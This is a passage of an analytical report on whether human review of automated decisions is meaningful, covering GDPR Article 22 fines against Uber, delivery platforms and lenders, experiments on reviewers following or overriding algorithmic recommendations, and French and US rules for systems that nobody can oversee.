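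Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) confirms that Uber has appealed. The law firm adds that Uber's process would not necessarily have been lawful under the United Kingdom's more permissive rules, because Uber would still have had to inform drivers and offer them human review.

The fine goes to the Dutch state, so the drivers receive none of it. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers request their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

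### Token reviewers in Amsterdam and Vienna

Drivers had already taken Uber to court in Amsterdam themselves. The district court ordered Uber to reinstate five British drivers and one Dutch driver, whom the company had accused of fraud (Butler, 2021, *Court tells Uber to reinstate five UK drivers sacked by automated process*). It held that the decisions to dismiss them had been "based solely on automated processing". But Uber had not appeared in court, so the judges had only the drivers' account of how it made its decisions.

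Uber did defend itself in a separate case brought by drivers from the UK and Portugal, and at first it won. It explained that the software only flagged possible fraud. Employees of a specialist team in Kraków then investigated, and two of them had to agree before Uber dismissed anyone. In March 2021, the district court accepted that this human review took the dismissals out of Article 22.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, holding that Uber had not shown the team's involvement to be much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not established what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers in person before dismissing them. Requiring two employees to agree did not solve the problem, because if neither hears the driver's explanation for a detour, such as a closed road, the second cannot correct the first one's mistake.

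The Court of Appeal made Uber prove that its human review was real. The drivers would almost certainly have lost if they had been required to prove that it wasn't, because they had never seen the review team at work and had little evidence beyond the messages Uber sent them.

On the same day, the court decided two cases about access to information, one against Uber and one against Ola, a ride-hailing company that then operated in the UK. It held that drivers were subject to automated decisions when software allocated rides, set prices or calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud. The companies had to explain the main factors behind these decisions and could not withhold everything as a trade secret. The EU's Court of Justice took much the same position two years later in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

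The drivers won the right to explanations but did not get their jobs back. In October 2023 the district court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 because it had still not adequately explained its decisions to two of the dismissed drivers. This corresponds to 146 days of delay at the €4,000 a day that the Court of Appeal had set.

The ruling on rides and prices matters for a much larger claim now before the Dutch courts. In *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from its summons, the Dutch foundation WIE International accuses Uber of breaching Article 22 whenever software decides which driver is offered a trip and how much she earns from it. It is suing on behalf of everyone who has driven for Uber since December 2020 in the Netherlands, the UK or five other countries. The foundation wants Uber to stop the practice, delete the data it used to train its models and pay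 compensation.

Economists hired by the foundation estimate that 48% of the drivers in their Dutch data came to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the British data, they estimate that 66.7% lost an average of £5,337. These are preliminary estimates by one side, and the Dutch figure implies that about half the drivers did not lose. Uber could therefore respond to the damages claim by arguing that the system did not cause a loss to drivers as a group, but this would not show that a person had taken part in the decisions.

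Austrian courts have considered whether human review by a public body was merely token. Austria's employment service developed a model that sorted job-seekers into three groups by their chances of finding work, and the data protection authority prohibited it in August 2020. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December because advisers made the final decision and had instructions not to adopt the model's results uncritically. In December 2023, two weeks after *SCHUFA*, the Supreme Administrative Court set this ruling aside. It held that an adviser's formal decision was not enough, and that the lower court had to find out how strongly advisers relied on the model's result, which their instructions alone could not show.

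### Delivery riders in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined two delivery companies in the summer of 2021. One of them, Foodinho, which runs the Glovo platform in Italy, had to pay €2.6 million. Its software scored about 19,000 riders, based partly on ratings from customers and restaurants. Riders with higher scores could book working hours earlier, so those with low scores found the busy evenings already taken. The Garante objected that Foodinho had not properly explained the system and had no procedure for riders to obtain human intervention or contest their score.

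Deliveroo was fined €2.5 million for similar failings in how it assigned orders and working hours to about 8,000 riders. By then, the company had stopped using its system for booking hours.

In these decisions, the Garante could establish the breach by asking for the procedure that Article 22(3) requires and finding that the companies had none, without having to compare good reviewers with bad ones. A Milan court nevertheless annulled Foodinho's fine as excessive, but in September 2023 Italy's highest court overturned that judgment and sent the case back.

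The Garante fined Foodinho a second time in November 2024, for €5 million. It had opened an investigation after a young rider died in a road accident in Florence in 2022 and the platform then sent a standard message saying his account had been deactivated. The Garante found that the company sent riders such messages without telling them how to contest the decision, and ordered it to let people review automated decisions to block an account.

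### Credit refusals and credit scores

German authorities have fined lenders for failing to explain automated refusals. In May 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after its software refused a credit card to a man with a high regular income and a good credit score. When he asked why, the bank sent him general information about its scoring method that did not show what had counted against him. The authority held that the bank should have told him which data and factors led to the refusal. The bank cooperated and accepted the fine.

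Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 in September 2025 for not adequately answering customers who asked why they had been refused credit cards. The company's software had rejected several applicants with good credit standing. Sweden's fine of 7.5 million kronor on Klarna was instead for an omission in the general notice that the bank gave everyone.

The two German fines together come to less than a thousandth of Uber's. The companies had offered no human assessment before the refusal either, but they were fined for how they responded to customers' questions afterward. A lender that automated its refusals and explained them well would have avoided these fines, provided it qualified for an exception to the ban.

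Three more recent decisions deal more directly with credit scoring. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 the Austrian authority held automated credit scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22. Two months later, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated individual scores. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on potential customers before visiting their homes.

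These cases follow from the Court of Justice's ruling in *SCHUFA* that a score can itself be a decision if lenders draw strongly on it. They also extend the dispute beyond loans. A household that wants solar panels may not expect a credit check before anyone has inspected the roof, and if the company loses interest after the check, the household may never connect this with its score.

### A letter to the Dutch tax administration

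The Dutch authority was gentler with the tax administration. Earlier in 2025, it had examined the administration's more than 100 tools for selecting tax returns and taxpayers. On 8 August, it wrote to the responsible state secretary and "urgently" asked for a plan to test every tool against the law (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025). It set a deadline of 1 December 2025 but imposed no penalty.

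The authority was worried about the selection criteria as well as the gaps in human involvement described earlier. For more than half the tools, the administration had justified the criteria only by general experience or had not documented any justification. Suppose a tool selects returns from cleaning companies because inspectors have long thought such companies unreliable. If most of the owners come from the same immigrant community, the tool may discriminate against that community. An official who reviews the selected returns will not notice, because she does not see the others. The administration also did not appear to check regularly for discrimination.

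The authority wanted the administration to investigate and deal with the risk of discrimination, and to repeat the check periodically. As in its 2024 advice, meaningful human review had to come before any significant effect, and selection could not automatically have other serious consequences. The administration also had to reconsider whether it needed a specific law for such tools, and to apply the same tests to every new tool before using it.

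The tax administration and the authority used different terms. The tax administration preferred the term meaningful human "contribution" to a decision, to distinguish it from the human intervention that people can request afterwards. The distinction is sound, but a contribution could be as slight as choosing the criteria years earlier, which would not satisfy the authority.

The authority intended to respond to the plan in early 2026, publish its assessment and then monitor the work. It is unclear what the plan contained or how the authority judged it.

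The treatment was milder even though the authority had the power to impose a fine. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in the Netherlands* (2026) notes that Dutch public bodies can also be fined, and in 2022 the authority had fined the tax administration €3.7 million over an unlawful blacklist of suspected fraudsters. In 2025, though, it had not established that any particular tool breached Article 22. A tool that only selects returns for an inspector to review may not significantly affect the taxpayer, and in that case the law does not require a person to check the selection first.

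### How few cases turned on the quality of review

The table sorts the main cases by the failing that mattered most to the outcome. Several cases involved more than one failing. Foodinho, for example, gave its riders neither a human decision nor a way to contest the automated one.

| Main failing | Case | Result and latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| No human at all | Uber, Dutch authority, 2026 | €824,990,000; under appeal |
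| No human at all | Uber, Amsterdam district court, 2021 | Six drivers to be reinstated; Uber had not appeared |
| No human at all | Credit scoring, Austrian authority, 2025 | Held unlawful under Article 22 |
| Token human | Uber dismissals, Amsterdam Court of Appeal, 2023 | Uber to explain its decisions; €584,000 for delay |
| Missing explanation or means to contest | Uber and Ola, Amsterdam Court of Appeal, 2023 | Companies to explain allocation, prices and scores |
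| Missing explanation or means to contest | Foodinho, Italian authority, 2021 | €2.6 million; annulled, then sent back to the lower court in 2023 |
| Missing explanation or means to contest | Deliveroo, Italian authority, 2021 | €2.5 million |
| Missing explanation or means to contest | Foodinho, Italian authority, 2024 | €5 million and an order to allow human review |
| Missing explanation or means to contest | Klarna, Swedish authority, 2022 | 7.5 million kronor |
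| Missing explanation or means to contest | Bank, Berlin authority, 2023 | €300,000; accepted |
| Missing explanation or means to contest | Financial company, Hamburg authority, 2025 | €492,000 |
| Missing explanation or means to contest | SCHUFA, German administrative court, 2025 | SCHUFA to explain individual scores |

Only one of the twelve, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's ruling on Uber's dismissals, was decided on whether reviewers had done enough. The judges found that Uber had not proved its reviewers had done enough, but did not establish how long the team in Kraków had spent on each driver or how often it had disagreed with the software. The Austrian case about job-seekers raised the same issue, but the Supreme Administrative Court left it to the lower court to examine what the advisers did.

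The list is incomplete. CMS points out that the Dutch authority decides which fines to publish, and a regulator may also persuade a company to change its process without issuing a decision. Cases about weak review might be more common among the unpublished ones, because a company that already has reviewers can avoid a fine by offering to train them better. If so, other companies cannot learn from those cases what counts as adequate review.

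#### The company has the evidence

A solely automated decision looks the same from outside as one that an employee rubber-stamped. A driver whose account is closed by software alone would get the same message if an employee had clicked "confirm" after two seconds.

An investigator can follow the process once to show that no human took part. If the software sends a refusal without waiting for an employee's approval, every refusal it sends that way is solely automated. Token review is much harder to prove. The investigator needs records of how long each reviewer had a file open, what the reviewer could see and how often they disagreed with the software, and probably interviews with reviewers who depend on the company for their jobs. Some reviewers will have read their files properly, so a finding about one may not apply to another.

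The company may also lack this evidence. For some of its tools, the Dutch tax administration could not tell its regulator whether a person was involved.

The Court of Appeal's method avoids the difficulty by counting the absence of proof against the company. This fits the GDPR, which requires controllers to be able to show that they comply. A company with conscientious reviewers could lose merely because it kept poor records, but that risk seems tolerable. Recording a review takes little effort compared with carrying it out, and a company that learns of the requirement can start the next day.

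#### Few people complain

In the Dutch survey described earlier, only about 1% of respondents, or roughly 14 people, had taken an unexplained adverse decision to the data protection authority.

People also complain about the failures they can see. A customer who asks a bank for its reasons and gets a page of generalities already has the evidence, and the Berlin authority needed little more than the customer's question and the bank's answer. When an employee approves a file without reading it, the customer does not know there is anything to complain about. It is unsurprising, then, that missing explanations make up two thirds of the table.

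The larger cases against Uber depended on organisations that could gather many small grievances. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme combined the French drivers' grievances, and PersonalData.io helped the drivers obtain their data. According to Butler, a drivers' union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange were behind the British case. Job applicants and borrowers rarely have similar organisations. Unlike drivers, who meet at airports and compare their earnings, people refused a loan by the same software will probably never meet.

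#### Appeals take years

The French drivers complained in 2020, and the fine came six years later, about four years after the practices it punished had ended. Uber is still contesting the two earlier fines that resulted from the same complaint. Until a court confirms the newest fine, another company can reasonably regard the authority's reading of Article 22 as only an opinion.

Courts do not always uphold such opinions. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that authorities had announced. A court in Rome, for instance, annulled a €15 million fine on OpenAI because it considered that the Italian authority had no jurisdiction. An authority with a limited budget therefore has good reason to choose cases it can prove easily. A finding that no human reviewed a decision is easier to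 defend through two appeals than a finding that the human did not review it carefully enough.

Authorities seldom impose fines. According to PPC Land, the Netherlands did so in 0.03% of its cases between 2018 and 2023. But individual fines can be very large. Uber's equals about 72% of the total value of GDPR fines that authorities across the European Economic Area issued in 2025.

For a company that now uses software alone, the cheapest response to these cases is to have an employee review the software's decisions and to write better letters to the people it refuses. The letters would be a real improvement. The review might be too, but only the Amsterdam ruling gives the company much reason to care whether the employee has time to read the files. Uber says that its current policies include human review, but the fine concerns years in which nobody reviewed the decisions, so it does not settle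 whether the people who now review deactivations do more than the team in Kraków did.

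## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Uber now has people review its deactivations, which would count as a safeguard under every law described so far. These laws are based on the assumption that a person who looks at the software's output will notice when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption in many experiments, with mostly discouraging results.

A reviewer can fail by accepting a wrong output, by overturning a correct one, or by treating some groups worse than others when deciding which outputs to overturn. Fixing one of these failures can make another worse. For example, a reviewer who learns to distrust the software will probably accept fewer of its mistakes but also overturn more of its correct decisions.

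### Green's survey of 41 policies

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on how people should oversee algorithms in government. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". Green compared each approach with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably do what any of them requires.

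In his view, restricting solely automated decisions encourages organisations to add a nominal reviewer. It also does nothing in courts and child welfare offices, where a person usually makes the final decision already. Leaving officials their discretion helps little if they judge the software's outputs badly. Police officers in London, for instance, believed a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were.

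Green objected that none of the documents defined "meaningful". Regulators have since defined it, but his more serious objection, to the expectation that a reviewer would be able to override the software, understand it and weigh all the relevant information, still applies. American judges can override risk scores, and they often do so to detain people whom the software recommends releasing. Explanations can make people trust a wrong output more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

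He traces these failures to a mismatch that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". An authority buys software because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to recognise when the software is wrong, which can be harder than making the prediction themselves.

Green's second main claim is that oversight rules make flawed systems acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this reasoning circular. If the score may not change any sentence, using it is pointless, and if it does change sentences, the judge's discretion has not removed the court's worries about its accuracy. He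 wants authorities to prove that oversight works before they use an algorithm.

Green also argues that if officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent human corrections, they should improve it or stop using it. This seems right for a system whose errors reviewers can't detect. But software can be too unreliable to decide alone and still help a person decide better, as a spelling checker does. Whether a reviewer is a useful check therefore has to be established for each task. Green mentions an exception in which staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's mistaken scores.

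### Accepting a wrong output

Recruitment is a good test of deference because many employers rely on a human check. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. The researchers recruited 528 people online to act as reviewers. Each participant read a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to choose three applicants to interview. Two applicants were white men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men, all equally qualified. The fifth lacked the qualifications and was included to disguise the experiment's purpose.

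The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants chose between job applicants four times, for jobs ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. They first worked without recommendations and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how real language models had ranked CVs. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured white or non-white applicants, participants favoured the same group. With severe bias, they followed the recommendations about 90% of the time. Some participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant still followed them.

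The experiment made the software's bias hard for reviewers to detect. The four main applicants were equally qualified, so no single choice was a mistake, and the bias showed only when the researchers added up hundreds of choices. A participant who saw two white men recommended for one job could hardly tell that the software always preferred white men for such jobs. Recruiters who examine one shortlist at a time have the same difficulty, which is another reason to have someone look for patterns across many decisions.

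The participants were also not professional recruiters, but experts can be misled too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system.

People do not necessarily learn from experience with a bad system. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, a Parliament Magazine article by researchers, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article also gives examples of successful oversight, such as child welfare workers in the UK who corrected wrong advice.

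*Bias in the Loop* (2025) had 2,784 participants check an AI system's suggestions while extracting greenhouse gas figures from company reports. It found that participants' attitudes towards AI predicted their performance better than their demographic characteristics did. Employers would therefore do better to judge reviewers on test cases with planted errors than by age or education.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains two terms that psychologists use. An error of commission is following wrong advice from software, and an error of omission is missing a problem because the software did not point it out. The laws mainly address errors of commission. Suppose benefits software fails to alert a caseworker that a claimant qualifies for a disability supplement. The claimant loses money, but nobody has refused her anything, so there may be no decision for a reviewer to check or for her to contest.

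### Overturning a correct output

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals in the summer of 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act, and found the opposite tendency. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and then play a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. They used the results to train software to predict who would do well at the sums and who would repay.

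The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Only some of them saw the software's grades. Each professional's pay depended on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had solved, or how much that applicant had repaid.

Even when the software gave one applicant an overall grade two points higher than the other's, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. As a result, professionals who saw the grades earned no more than those who decided alone. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the software.

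Two differences may explain why these professionals deferred so much less than the participants in the American experiment. They had stated their preferences before they saw any grades, and their applicants differed in education, income and interview results, so they had reasons to disagree. In the American experiment, the qualified applicants were equally good, and participants lost nothing by following the recommendation. Neither group's rate of deference is therefore a safe estimate for reviewers in a benefits office.

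Concern for their reputation may also lead people to reject good advice. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found in a workplace experiment that workers relied less on AI recommendations when others could see how much they relied on them. The drop was equivalent to overruling about one in seven of the recommendations that workers otherwise accepted. In the Polish job centres, by contrast, staff avoided making corrections because the system recorded each one. Monitoring can make reviewers more or less likely to follow the machine, depending on whether they expect criticism for disagreeing or for agreeing.

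The damage from overturning correct outputs grows as the software improves. With *e* again the software's error rate, *c* the share of errors caught and *f* the share of correct outputs overturned, review reduces the total number of wrong decisions only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of the software's wrong decisions and overturns 3% of its correct ones. If the software gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, the reviewer corrects 40 of them and overturns 27 of the 900 correct decisions, so the number of wrong decisions falls from 100 to 87. If better software gets only 20 cases wrong, the same reviewer corrects eight and overturns about 29 correct decisions, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 20 to about 41.

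This calculation gives all mistakes equal weight, but the law need not. If the reviewer looks only at refusals of a subsistence benefit, the eight people whose wrong refusals she reverses may have had nothing to live on, whereas the 29 correct refusals she overturns lose the authority some money in payments to people who did not qualify. A legislator could reasonably accept that cost, even though the reviewer makes the process less accurate overall.

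### People and AI together

The best-known meta-analysis on this subject, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. It combined the results of 106 experimental studies from 2020 to 2023, most of them on systems that did not generate text or images. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

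According to a summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), the losses occurred in decision tasks, while tasks such as writing showed gains. The combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but it did better than either alone when the people were better. This fits the calculation above, since accurate software leaves a reviewer few errors to correct and many correct outputs to wrongly change. The studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no clear gain or loss compared with whichever was better, the people or the AI.

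The same researchers have since built a version that AI agents update automatically. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, all about generative AI. It measures differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Systems studied | Mostly not generative | Generative AI only |
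| Combination compared with people alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| Combination compared with the better of person and AI | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

If performance is normally distributed, an advantage of 0.53 means the average person working with AI does as well as someone at about the 70th percentile of those working alone. The two analyses cover different systems and tasks, so the larger loss in the second comparison does not show that people have become worse at working with AI.

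The 2026 figures warrant some caution because fewer than a tenth of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone, results varied widely between experiments, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. They also excluded simple predictive models, so the analysis provides little evidence about credit scores or fraud flags. The 2024 results are older but more relevant to those systems.

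Both comparisons matter to the law, but for different purposes. A court deciding whether to give its clerks an AI assistant should compare their work with and without it, and the evidence there is encouraging. A lender that adds a reviewer to software it already uses should compare the reviewed decisions with the software's own. The average result of that second comparison suggests that a reviewer who is worse at the task than the software will make the decisions less accurate.

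### Overturning along lines of prejudice

Judges provide the clearest evidence of selective overriding. Green cites several studies that found American judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Giving judges the scores therefore widened racial disparities in pretrial detention, even though the judges had full discretion. Stevenson's study of Kentucky found that judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations at first but gradually returned towards their old habits, so a short evaluation might have missed this change.

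The Joint Research Centre's experiment tested for the same failure in hiring and lending. The researchers made two versions of their software: a "generic" one that used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less so, and a "fair" one that used neither. They told the professionals which version they were using, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

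The warning did not help, because the professionals followed the generic version as readily as the fair one. Without software, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair version, they stopped favouring women but still favoured Germans. With the generic version, they discriminated against women and Italians. Although the professionals often ignored the software, the generic version influenced enough of their choices to reverse the gender bias.

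Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals' stated preferences affected their choices to the same degree whether they saw the fair grades, the generic grades or none. The software did not increase the influence of their prejudices, as the researchers had feared it might, but it did not reduce it either. An Italian applicant whom the fair software graded highly could still lose the job to a German because a person made the final decision. The researchers conclude that the professionals overrode the fair software partly to suit their prejudices, which is a stronger claim than their data support.

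Thirteen of the professionals also took part in interviews and workshops. When their employer's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the employer first. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. So a reviewer may have the authority that the definitions of meaningful involvement require and still not use it to help the applicant.

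### Who takes the blame

Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the software blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who called the case "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer, although neither had chosen to use the system and the chief admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

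The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator can take the blame for an accident she had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation responsible for it.

Green adds that oversight lets an organisation promote a model's strengths but play down its role when challenged. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its model as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people criticised it. Managers can take credit for introducing such a system if it works well, and blame the adviser for not correcting it if it fails.

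*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of the phrase "human in the loop". In robotics, a loop means that a controller receives information from sensors and sends instructions back to the machine. Software that refuses a loan has no such loop, and the phrase doesn't specify what the person sees, when she can intervene or whether her intervention changes anything. The paper calls it "humanwashing" when organisations use such language to make a system look safe, by analogy with the greenwashing of polluting products. It offers no new data on how common the practice is.

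The paper points out that a nominal reviewer can also deprive people of rights that apply only when a decision is solely automated, including the right to an explanation. An applicant would then have no effective check on the decision and no means of finding out what went wrong.

The criticism applies less well to formal liability, because the GDPR and the AI Act place their duties on organisations. The Dutch data protection authority, for example, fined Uber rather than an employee. But a reviewer can still lose her job over a mistake she had 30 seconds to prevent. The EU's Platform Work Directive is unusual in protecting overseers from punishment for doing their work.

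### What accuracy does not measure

Defenders of human review reply that catching errors is only one of its purposes. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, argues that human oversight also serves fairness, by which it means accountability and empathy. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, include dignity, legitimacy and accountability among the reasons for oversight, although they doubt that overseers perform well. If a loan applicant has a right to be heard, a lender cannot satisfy that right by showing that its software is right 95% of the time.

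The hiring and lending experiments also left out much of what a reviewer might contribute. The Joint Research Centre deliberately gave its software and its professionals the same information about each applicant. This made the comparison fair, but it meant the professionals could not discover facts that the software lacked. In real life, an applicant can supply such facts, as the woman with her former husband's debt could. The professionals thought they were most useful in judging an applicant's particular situation. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, similarly found in a case study of lending that human judgement was indispensable in ambiguous cases.

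This reply is convincing for reviewers who speak to the person concerned or at least read what that person has written. It is much less convincing for reviewers who only reread the software's data, like Uber's team in Kraków. Such reviewers give a second opinion on the same facts, so it is reasonable to judge them by how often they are right.

Responsibility also requires some control. If an official has the time and information to decide differently, an applicant can fairly ask her to justify a refusal, whatever her error rate. An official who approves 600 cases a day can't explain each decision, even if she signs it. The argument from responsibility therefore supports only the demanding definitions of human involvement, which exclude token review.

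### What has helped reviewers

Reviewers have performed better in trials after some changes to their task, such as deciding before they see the software's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* and Green both cite experiments in which deciding first reduced over-reliance, which supports the Dutch data protection authority's advice that reviewers do so.

Explanations have had mixed effects. Several older experiments found that they made people rely more on wrong outputs, while Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that AI improved people's performance more when it came with an explanation. The difference probably depends partly on how easily people can check the explanation. *Trusting the Tool* cites a study in which explanations reduced over-reliance if checking the output was easy compared with doing the task alone. The Joint Research Centre's professionals saw plus and minus signs showing how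 each characteristic had affected a grade, but the signs gave them nothing to verify. A loan officer would learn more from a link to the unpaid debt that lowered the score, because she could open the record and check whether the debt was the applicant's.

A trial on court files tested explanations of this kind. When someone sued for a debt does not respond, an American court can issue a default judgment for the creditor, but must first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that the court should have refused judgment in 4% of the cases because of serious defects, and should have reduced the amount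 in another 10%. People miss errors even without software to defer to, and the people affected by these errors rarely complain, since only 6% of defendants in such cases respond.

Researchers built an assistant that uses language models to assess each requirement and cites the passages or tables in the file that support its recommendation. In a controlled trial, 66 law students reviewed cases. Those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest for requirements that involved searching through many pages, where students with the assistant made up to 62% fewer errors.

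Dividing the work between people and software may help too. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people and software together did better when they handled different parts of a task. Canada's immigration department divided its work permit decisions in a similar way. However, the meta-analysis presents this result as exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

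The evidence on prejudice is thinner. In the American recruitment experiment, some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link a group with, for example, high or low status. They were 13% more likely to choose applicants who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job. The university describes this as a 13% drop in bias, but participants took the test and chose applicants in one session, so it is unknown whether the effect would last through a year of recruitment. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness made decisions fairer in an experiment on parole. The researchers simulated the recommendations and explanations, and acknowledge that real systems might persuade people differently.

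In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, warning the professionals did not work, but removing gender from the model did. The professionals still preferred Germans, so an employer that corrects its software also has to check how its recruiters use the results.

It is also uncertain how well the successful methods work under time pressure. The law students in the court trial had more time than the Los Angeles attorneys. Worledge and colleagues therefore call their test conservative, because hurried attorneys make more mistakes that an assistant could prevent. But an attorney with four minutes for a file of about 55 pages may not open the citations, and unopened citations would protect the defendant no better than an unexplained recommendation.

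## What the law requires when no one can oversee the system

A citation or a second opinion doesn't help when no reviewer could catch an error because the software is too opaque to understand, acts too fast, or handles more cases than the available staff can check. Few laws explicitly require an organisation to stop using such software. The clearest example of this requirement is a French ruling on software that changes its own rules.

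### The French rule on self-revising algorithms

In 2018 the French parliament adapted its 1978 data protection act to the GDPR. The new text let public authorities base individual decisions solely on an algorithm, under certain conditions. Opponents challenged it before the Constitutional Council, which can review an act before it takes effect. They argued that a self-learning algorithm might revise the rules it applied, so an authority would no longer know how its own decisions were made.

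The Council upheld the provision in decision 2018-765 DC, but read it narrowly. An authority may let an algorithm assess someone's situation only under rules and criteria that the controller has defined in advance. The controller must also understand the processing, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to the person in detail how it worked in their case. An authority therefore may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without control and validation by the controller.

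The ruling requires people to control the rules a system applies, but not to review each case beforehand. Suppose a housing benefit office uses a model that retrains itself every night on the previous day's cases. On Monday it refuses a student with an income of €900 a month, and on Tuesday it accepts another in the same position. No official chose the change or can explain it, so the office may not let the model decide alone. But if the office trains a new version every three months, and officials test and approve it before use, the model may decide alone even though no officer reads the files.

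A model that is trained once and then stays fixed does not revise its own rules, but it may be just as hard to understand as one that does, so the duty to explain each decision in detail could still rule it out. The Council also barred authorities from deciding solely by an algorithm if they cannot disclose how it works without revealing a protected secret. The Court of Justice was more lenient in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which lets a court or regulator examine the secret and decide how much of it the person may see.

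The ruling does not cover banks or employers, and it does not stop an official from using a self-revising model as one source among several. Breaches may also go unnoticed, because people who receive an unwelcome decision tend to contest the result and cannot see how the authority reached it.

### The US rule for federal agencies

The United States has a broader rule for its federal agencies, memorandum M-25-21. Russell Vought issued it in April 2025 as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for those agencies. The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), requires minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. A system can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency cannot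 avoid the rule by adding a reviewer.

The minimum practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, training for operators and suitable human oversight. People affected by a decision must also have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed these practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality".

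The agency has to switch off only the part that relies on AI. If a benefits agency's case management program includes a model that rates claims for fraud, the agency must stop the ratings but can keep the rest of the program. To do this safely, it presumably needs another way to choose which claims to check, ready on the day the ratings stop.

This comes close to a ban on high-impact systems that nobody can oversee, but the memorandum leaves agencies several ways to keep using them. One, in a footnote, covers safety mechanisms that must act immediately to prevent harm, such as a device that shuts off leaking gas. Because human approval is impracticable in these cases, the agency must find another suitable form of oversight. This is reasonable for a gas valve, where waiting for approval would endanger the people the rule protects, but it is a poor argument for refusing someone a benefit within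 seconds.

An agency's chief AI officer can also waive one or more of the minimum practices for a particular system, and the memorandum does not exclude human oversight from this power. The officer must find in writing that complying would make people less safe or their rights less secure overall, or that it would be "an unacceptable impediment" to the agency's essential work. An agency with 2,000 claims a day and two reviewers could argue that proper oversight would halt its payments, so the waiver is available when an agency has too few staff to oversee its system.

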